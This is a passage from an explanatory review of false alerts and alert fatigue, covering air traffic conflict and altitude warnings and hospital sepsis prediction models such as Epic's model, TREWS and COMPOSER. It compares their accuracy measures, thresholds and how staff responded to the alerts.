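Allendoerfer and colleagues also give a higher estimate, that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert started for 67% of the aircraft involved. Adding 67% of the remaining 38% of alerts to the original 62% gives about 87%. This total is rough because the 67% counts aircraft rather than alerts and includes flights near airports.

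### Whether false alerts slowed the controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested directly for a cry-wolf effect in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. They judged 47% of the alerts false. The journal article that followed, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports that 45% of 495 alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

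Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false alerts made controllers stop listening. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. They also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert started.

The FAA's voice recordings support this last finding. When controllers told a pilot about conflicting traffic before the alert, they typically did so about 95 seconds earlier. A traffic advisory describes the other aircraft, so the controller must already have seen it, although some early instructions to turn or descend may have been routine. 31% of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. A single radio exchange takes about 11 seconds, so these alerts ended before any response to them could have taken effect.

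The laboratory experiments make this result less surprising. The percentages are shares of alerts, so the PPV was about 72% at the best centre and 42% at the worst. Getty and colleagues found that most responses were still fast at a PPV of 39%, so even the worst centre's PPV may not have been low enough to produce a strong cry-wolf effect.

Radar tracks are also an imperfect record of what controllers do. An alert is true if the aircraft would have lost separation if nobody had acted, but once a controller turns one of them, nobody can observe what would have happened. Tracks don't include speech either. In the FAA recordings, about 90% of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict got a traffic advisory, and only about a third got an instruction. A study based on tracks alone would therefore miss many responses in which the controller spoke to the pilot.

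The two studies are probably not independent. Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Wickens for comments on their analysis, and they report that the FAA had funded New Mexico State University and Wickens's company, Alion, to study conflict alerts with the same data. Yet the studies' conclusions differ. Allendoerfer and colleagues write that nuisance alerts reduce controllers' trust and make them less sensitive to alerts, but they base this on research in other fields, and their own recordings did not measure trust or sensitivity.

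### The warning that was switched off on Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) explains that such a system alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be, so that they can tell the pilots. But the FAA had deliberately inhibited Guam's system.

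The NTSB's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), gives the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It lists the inhibited warning as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a web page about the accident, says the agency had inhibited the warning because of "reliability concerns". The concerns were probably about unwanted alerts, a familiar problem with the same warning elsewhere. At another facility, somebody had muted the warning's loudspeaker with paper and masking tape.

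The inhibited system on Guam gave controllers no alert to ignore, so the crash does not contradict the finding of Wickens and colleagues. It concerns a different danger, that an organisation may respond to unwanted alerts by removing the true ones too. A study of how controllers respond to alerts cannot detect this, because an inhibited system produces none.

Controllers often know what causes the unwanted alerts. In one of the FAA recordings, a pilot asks why flying a published approach correctly sets off low-altitude alerts. The controller replies that the computer's map of safe altitudes is wrong, that controllers have to pass on the warning anyway, and that he doesn't know whether anyone will ever fix the map.

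In 2000 the NTSB recommended that the FAA shrink the areas where it suppressed altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that leaving nuisance alerts on may be riskier than suppressing them. They propose that suppression work like a snooze button, so that an alert returns if the aircraft are still in conflict after, say, 20 seconds, or if the danger becomes more urgent. They also suggest that facilities search the logs for places where controllers keep suppressing alerts by hand, and correct the settings there. The report does not include a trial of these proposals.

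### Conflict alerts with one aircraft

Almost every alert was false in Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace had raised between January and November 2023. They checked how many aircraft each alert involved and whether those aircraft were really too close. Only two alerts were true, so 99.4% were false. (The paper itself gives 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in another.)

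The system combined radar positions with positions that aircraft broadcast, and in 229 cases the two did not match, so it treated one aircraft as two in nearly the same place. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. These 258 alerts came from faulty inputs rather than missing context, though a controller could see what had happened.

The other 55 false alerts each involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues attribute these alerts partly to the system's settings and partly to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace. In one example, closing the record set off an alert for two aircraft 1,000 feet apart in altitude. The controllers had created the context gap themselves, and they knew that closing the record could cause such alerts.

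Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said that false alerts increased their workload, and ten said that the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked what they usually did, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

Most of the controllers said they still checked alerts, even though the alerts were almost never true. The study did not observe them doing so, and checking may have been easy because the system averaged only about one alert a day. The Los Angeles en-route centre, by comparison, had 5,269 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours. Diack and colleagues found no incidents, but only two alerts in 11 months were true, so a cry-wolf effect had few chances to cause an incident.

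### What protected the controllers

The most likely explanation is that controllers watch the radar display continuously and know what they have told each pilot, so they often notice a conflict before the program detects it and can judge an alert quickly. This fits the chemical plant experiments, in which students rarely ignored alarms they could check unless they also had a third task. The US controllers were busy too, yet none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the hours that Allendoerfer and colleagues selected led to an operational error.

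Training and rules may also have helped. FAA procedures require controllers to evaluate every conflict alert "without delay", whereas the students were free to ignore an alarm. But none of these studies compares controllers with different training or rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The 2009 study may also have missed a real effect. It compared only five centres, and more than a quarter of alerts were false even at the best of them, so it had no baseline with reliable alerts. Only about 260 of the alerts were true. If earlier false alerts made controllers miss one true alert in a thousand, a sample of that size would probably not include any such misses, though that rate could matter a great deal across a country's air traffic.

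Between 2002 and 2006, the NTSB investigated 11 accidents in which it concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted properly on it. Allendoerfer and colleagues think that desensitisation from earlier false alerts may have contributed, but the accidents are not enough to establish that, or how often controllers miss alerts. Three of the 11 happened within minutes of a handoff, when one controller passes an aircraft to another. During a handoff, the computer may already list the aircraft under the second controller while the pilot is still talking to the first, and each controller may assume that the other will deal with the alert.

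A controller's own view of the traffic is also least helpful when the controller has overlooked something, which is when the alert is most needed. The FAA recordings contain few clear examples of this. After a conflict alert, only three aircraft first received an instruction plainly aimed at the conflict. The median delay was four seconds, which is fast, but three cases are too few to generalise from. Another 104 aircraft first received a traffic advisory, with a median delay of 78 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, but the recordings cannot rule out that some were slow to notice the alert.

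## The Epic sepsis model: a pandemic, and hospitals that differ

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. But the early symptoms are vague, and clinicians still miss cases. A ward nurse cannot watch every patient at once, so many hospitals use software that checks all their patients' records every few minutes.

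The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Every 15 minutes, the current version calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and nursing assessments in a patient's record. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

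Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic calculated the weights from the records of three health systems. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients.

### Version 1 and the clinicians' suspicions

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the alert threshold or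 on how common sepsis is, so a model can have a high AUROC even when most of its alerts are false. At an alert threshold of 6, version 1 flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were true.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. That definition may explain part of the disagreement. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83.

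A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the alerts came early enough to be useful. It covered 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. It used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, a sign that clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

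| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

People often mistakenly quote the AUROCs as the shares of sepsis patients that the model found. The University of Michigan's press release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains the calculation correctly but then reports that the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives the series as 87%, 63% and 53% of cases. The middle AUROC was 0.62, and the 63% may come from the 2021 study. The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a warning was too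 late.

Kamran and colleagues suggest that version 1 depended partly on clinicians' judgement. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the score goes up once these orders enter the record. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert that follows such an order may be correct, but it is a nuisance alert if the doctor is already treating the patient.

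This explains only part of the drop, though. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the AUROC of this model fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model's drop was thus more than half as large as that of Epic's model. Sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the record contains less information.

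### More alerts from fewer patients

Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert increased from 9% to 21%.

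The study did not measure accuracy, so the rise in alerts does not show that the pandemic made the model less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which left them with fewer patients who were relatively well. But even if none of the 3,525 patients who were no longer there would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with an alert only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than usual. Many of these patients may really have been in danger, since more than a quarter of people hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

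In the factory example, a new lubricant made healthy machines set off more alerts. In a hospital, more alerts can instead mean that more patients are seriously ill, and the PPV may then stay the same or improve. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that found version 1 distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

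The pandemic could still create a context gap in how staff used the alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections. So an alert could correctly identify a dangerously ill patient but prompt a response unsuited to a viral disease.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. The pause also stopped any true warnings, as inhibiting the altitude warning on Guam had. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the pause harmed any patients. They argue that hospitals need to be able to assess alerts quickly and disable them when necessary. An alert count is useful for this because it is available immediately. But staff cannot tell from the count alone whether the model is failing or the ward is full of very sick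 patients, so they also need to check a sample of the flagged patients.

### Old training data in intensive care

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) did measure how accuracy changes over time, in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to train their own neural networks, which were unrelated to Epic's model, on patients from 2008–2010. Four hours after a patient was admitted to intensive care, the networks predicted whether the patient would develop sepsis within a week. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues then tested the networks on later patients.

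The old model's AUROC on patients from 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from those years. Guo and colleagues calculated what would happen if staff acted on every predicted risk above 10%. The old model's hit rate fell from 65% on patients from its own period to 57% on the later ones, its false alarm rate rose from 28% to 36%, and its PPV fell from 22% to 16%. Both PPVs match a base rate of about 11%, so the PPV fell because the model made more errors, not because sepsis became rarer. For every 100 patients, there were seven more false alerts and one more missed case.

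Retraining on data from 2008 to 2016 brought the PPV on the 2017–2019 patients back to 22% and raised the hit rate to 76%. Guo and colleagues also tried several training methods designed to find patterns that stay the same across periods, but these did no better than ordinary retraining. Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator worsened less over time than predictions of sepsis, so a hospital cannot assume that all its models go out of date at the same rate. The records give only three-year periods, which are too coarse to show how often a hospital should retrain.

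### Version 2 at four health systems

Hospitals can retrain version 2 of Epic's model on their own records (local fine-tuning). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done so: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. For each system, the study found the threshold at which version 2 flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and compared the alerts at that threshold.

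| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Emory would catch more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also get more false alerts.

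The hit rates leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because these scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan, so version 2 gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Timing causes this context gap, since the laboratory will soon supply the missing blood count. How often the gap occurs depends on how fast the hospital draws and processes blood.

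The researchers also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC on those scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and its true alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site.

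The comparison may slightly favour version 2, because staff saw its alerts during the study but not those of version 1. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, and this makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A correct alert could also count as false, because the study recorded no sepsis if a patient had it but nobody ordered cultures and antibiotics.

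Dutta and colleagues tested how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 visits at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions they used.

They also report that version 2 did not become significantly less accurate when they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis, but their results are less clear. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores from after a culture or antibiotic order, but that definition already placed the start of sepsis at the first of those orders. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order was a harder test, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. However, a measure that summarises PPV across all thresholds improved, so this exclusion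 may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

### One patient, many predictions

In the four-system study, the PPV was 13% to 26% per visit but only 2% to 4% per prediction, using the same scores and thresholds. The per-visit PPV is the percentage of patients reaching the threshold who later developed sepsis during that stay. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the per-prediction PPV is the percentage of scores reaching the threshold that were followed by the onset of sepsis within four hours.

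Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold two days before sepsis begins and stays above it. This is one true alert when counted by visit, but 192 high scores when counted by prediction. Only the last 16 fall within four hours of sepsis, so the other 176 count as false. When Wong and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if sepsis began any time later in the stay, the PPV per prediction rose to between 13% and 26%.

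The relevant figure depends on how staff use the alert. If an alert adds the patient to a watchlist, the per-visit PPV is a reasonable guide to the workload. If a nurse goes to the bedside after each alert to look for sepsis that is about to start, the per-prediction figure is closer to what the nurse experiences. It still overstates the number of calls, because no hospital would send a new alert every 15 minutes for the same patient.

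*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) found an even larger difference. It evaluated version 2 without local tuning in 31,951 stays at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where staff did not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% per prediction, or about 24.

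Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-patient method makes a model look better than it is. In their own per-patient analysis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. The calculation therefore left out false alerts more than eight hours before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

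Their 0.62 is much lower than the per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 at the four tuned systems, but the methods differed. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were most likely to reach the threshold in the first two hours. Combining all hours in one calculation can raise the AUROC of a model that gives high scores to new arrivals, and comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage. The lack of local tuning may also have lowered the result.

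Hospitals often reduce repeated alerts by silencing them for a set time after the first one. When Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV stayed low. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC per prediction to 0.53. If a patient's first alert comes eight and a half hours before sepsis begins, it counts as false because it came more than eight hours before onset. The silence then blocks nearly all the alerts that would have counted as true.

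But the first alert may have helped this patient if a nurse checked and then watched more closely. The drop to 0.53 therefore partly reflects the eight-hour scoring rule. The danger is greater when the nurse checks, finds nothing wrong and moves on, because no further alert will come while the patient gets worse. A hospital could reduce this danger by letting an alert return early if the score rises sharply, much like the snooze button that Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed for air traffic control.

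### Whether local tuning helped

Local fine-tuning is a direct attempt to close a context gap. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records and trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits. Such training can capture any local pattern in the records, such as how often doctors there order a certain test, but it can't supply facts that nobody records.

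It is unclear how much tuning improved version 2, because all four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned the model before using it, leaving no untuned version for comparison. Version 2 also differs from version 1 in its model type and inputs, and any of these changes could explain why it did better.

The untuned model at Tufts had a per-patient AUROC of 0.86, which is within the range of the four tuned systems. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so the untuned model did not obviously lose accuracy at new hospitals. Its PPV of 14.5% was closer to Michigan's 13% than to Emory's 25%, although sepsis was about as common at Tufts as at Emory. Tuning could explain Emory's higher PPV, but so could differences between the patients or between the two studies' methods. A fair test would run the tuned and untuned models on the same patients at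 the same hospital.

Performance also varied between hospitals after tuning. Version 2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth, which include community and safety-net hospitals, and worst at the two large academic centres, which treat more complicated cases. Version 1 had shown a similar pattern. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

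The evidence for local validation and a local threshold is stronger than the evidence for tuning, because the four systems needed such different thresholds even after tuning the model. Epic's recommended threshold of 25 for initial evaluation would have produced a hit rate below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three.

### Rare events and missing facts

A low PPV can result from the rarity of sepsis or from the model's difficulty in telling patients with sepsis from those without it. MetroHealth's PPV was 20% and Michigan's was 13%, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, which should have made its PPV lower. MetroHealth's was higher because only 4% of its patients without sepsis set off an alert, compared with 17% of Michigan's. If Michigan had had MetroHealth's false alarm rate, its PPV would have been about 39%.

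Age groups at Tufts differed in the same way. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays by patients over 69 and 0.7% of stays by patients under 34, yet the PPV was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger one. About a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The PPV for the younger group is imprecise because that group had only 54 cases of sepsis.

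The rarity of sepsis explains most of the drop from per-visit to per-prediction PPV. The figures from the four systems imply that sepsis began within four hours of only about one score in 400. With a hit rate of 40%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be true. The actual rates were 3% to 7%. More local data might lower them, but probably not to 0.1%.

Michigan's high false alarm rate does not prove that the model lacked context either, since some patients without sepsis may look the same as patients with it on every available measure. The test from the first section is whether some available fact would have changed the answer. To apply it, a nurse or doctor would have to examine patients soon after an alert and record what ruled sepsis out. If the deciding fact was a recent operation that the model had no data on, the cause was a context gap. None of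 these studies did this, so the share of false alerts due to missing context is unknown. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside screening by nurses and team discussions to separate true alerts from false ones, and hospitals could collect this evidence at the same time.

### How staff responded

These validation studies measured the model's accuracy and contain very little about what nurses and doctors did with the alerts. The clearest evidence of a reaction is Michigan's pause, which followed complaints from nurses. The pause shows that the alerts had become a burden, but not whether nurses had begun to ignore them.

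Mirugwe's commentary reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, citing a 2024 article by Edelson and colleagues, *Early warning scores with and without artificial intelligence*. That title refers to early warning scores in general, not to sepsis alerts. Mirugwe does not name the health system or give the number of alerts. The commentary also misstates the 2024 Michigan results, so the 13% is weak evidence until someone confirms it against the original data.

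Even a confirmed figure would be hard to interpret, because a nurse may read an alert and go straight to the patient without clicking to acknowledge it, or click only to clear the screen. Mirugwe accepts that the figure reflects workload as well as the model's failures. A better measure would be how often and how soon staff examined the patient after an alert, with true and false alerts counted separately.

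Evidence on treatment is also mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used version 1. Dutta and colleagues describe another in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness could have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would have lowered the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

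## Two sepsis systems built around clinicians' work and notes

Two US university health systems have tried to include in their sepsis alerts some of what doctors see at the bedside or write in their notes. Developers at Johns Hopkins asked clinicians to judge each alert and changed the design in response to their comments. Researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) used a language model to search the doctors' notes before raising a doubtful alert. Both groups link their systems to fewer deaths, but the supporting studies did not assign patients at random.

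### What a clinician sees in TREWS

The Johns Hopkins Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates the risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and the patient's history. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The developers left antibiotics out of the medication data, which removed one way that version 1 of Epic's model may have picked up a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. All five hospitals used the same model, but the team set each hospital's threshold at the level that would have flagged 80% of sepsis cases in that hospital's past records.

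A TREWS alert is an icon in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. Clicking it opens a page with the estimated risks of sepsis and death, the treatments already under way and the measurements that went into the score. Stars mark the most important measurements. To choose them, the software replaces each value in turn with the population average and ranks the measurements by how much the predicted risk changes.

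A doctor or other senior clinician can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. A nurse can look at the patient first and pass the alert on if the patient has signs of a new or worsening infection or a change in mental state. Clinicians are not required to respond to the alert.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield et al., 2022) describes how staff shaped the system at one of the hospitals, which has 285 beds. For the first few months, the developers ran TREWS only in the emergency department while they attended staff meetings and refined the model. They also added a button for questions and comments. The most important change was to delay alerts until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted to verify an alert by looking at the patient. The delay loses some early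 warning, but a clinician who goes to the bedside is more likely to see something wrong.

### Who answered the alerts

TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). It flagged 82% of the 9,805 visits that met a definition of sepsis when Henry, Adams and colleagues later checked the records. Clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. In most earlier studies of such systems, clinicians responded to 6% to 45% of alerts, or the hospital needed dedicated staff to review them.

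Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is lower when measured from the records, where only 8,033 of the 31,591 flagged visits (25%) met the sepsis definition. The two methods also give different results for individual patients. About half of the 10,644 confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet the definition, and clinicians did not confirm 29% of the alerts they judged for patients who met it.

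Henry, Adams and colleagues contrast their results with a PPV of 2.4% for Epic's version 1, but that figure counts an alert as true only if sepsis began within the next 24 hours. A fairer comparison for TREWS's 25% is the 12% that the Michigan study found per hospital stay. TREWS's PPV is still higher, even though sepsis was rarer in its study, but the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Most TREWS alerts were therefore false by either standard, but clinicians still answered nearly all of them. This fits the chemical plant experiments, in which students kept checking a poor alarm as long as they had a quick way to check it and enough time to do so. The TREWS alerts also took little of anyone's time. The 1,965 clinicians who used the system entered 28,243 judgements, about 14 each in up to two years.

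The study contains one possible sign of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to answer an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. They may instead have been busy, though a high number of new admissions was not associated with slower answers. The alert count included both true and false alerts, so the result does not show that false alerts caused the delay.

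Whether an alert from TREWS was answered in time depended more on who received it than on which patient it concerned. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to answer in time, and so were clinicians who had recently answered another alert. Using TREWS may have led clinicians to trust it, or clinicians who already liked it may have kept using it.

Henry, Adams and colleagues also examined 2,463 alerts on patients who met the sepsis definition and later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts. They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. A bedside examination can mislead clinicians, particularly early in the illness, unlike the heat image in the chemical plant.

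### Why clinicians came to trust it

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous alert, a pop-up based on fixed rules. One doctor found the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it compared each measurement with a fixed limit. Their limited understanding did not bother them much, and they seldom had time to study features such as the starred measurements. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Recommendations from colleagues also helped, as did evidence that the developers had tested it on patients like theirs. They valued being able to ask the developers why the system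 worked as it did.

The clinicians also knew that TREWS had a context gap. One emergency doctor said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." They used it as a second check and relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Several worried that others would stop assessing patients for themselves, the overtrust that researchers have observed in mammography.

The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before they saw symptoms. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would need to see cases where someone dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could provide such cases by telling clinicians what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

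The interviews explain trust better than distrust, because the researchers recruited people who used TREWS in their daily work, and anyone who had given up on it was unlikely to take part. All 20 clinicians also worked at the same hospital, and some of the study's authors had developed the system.

### Declining to predict

UCSD's model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates every hour whether sepsis will begin within the next four hours. Its inputs are vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, medications and existing illnesses. It uses conformal prediction to reject cases that differ too much from its training data, whether because of a data entry error or an unfamiliar kind of patient (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*).

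In its general form, conformal prediction gives each case a score for how unusual it is, then compares a new case with n reference cases:

p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

The model declines to predict if p is below a chosen limit. Suppose there are 999 reference patients, the limit is 1%, and somebody types a temperature of 73°C instead of 37°C. If no reference patient is as unusual as that, p is 1 in 1,000, so the model declines to predict. If new patients come from the same population as the reference patients, the model will wrongly decline to predict for at most about 1% of them. The method is not guaranteed to detect every patient who comes from a different population.

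In their review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write that COMPOSER labels such cases "indeterminate" to avoid unnecessary alarms. They report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for it in six groups of patients at two health systems. A model that declines difficult cases tends to look more accurate on the rest, so hospitals should ask what share of patients it declined. Staff also need to know when it has declined, because if the screen shows nothing, a nurse may assume that the risk is low when the model has made no prediction.

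Declining to make a prediction does not help when a relevant fact is missing from a system's data, as the factory's cleaning days were. Internal bleeding, like sepsis, can cause low blood pressure and a fast pulse. The doctor's notes may make it obvious which one a patient has, but COMPOSER does not use them.

### Reading the notes in doubtful cases

Shashikumar and colleagues therefore added a language model that searches the notes, but only when COMPOSER's score is in an uncertain range. Used alone, COMPOSER raises an alert at a score of 0.6. In the extended system, a score above 0.75 always triggers an alert, a score below 0.5 never does, and scores in between go to the language model. Lowering the minimum score from 0.6 to 0.5 is meant to catch more cases of sepsis, while searching the notes is meant to remove the extra false alerts.

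The software divides all the notes written since the patient arrived into short passages. For each of about 50 signs and symptoms, such as fever, low urine output or vomiting blood, it retrieves the five most relevant passages and queries the language model about whether the sign is present. It runs each query three times and uses the majority answer.

The language model does not make the diagnosis. A separate calculator uses its answers to rank 19 conditions, which are severe sepsis and 18 illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and internal bleeding. For each condition D, it applies Bayes' theorem to the signs found in the notes:

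P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … / P(signs)

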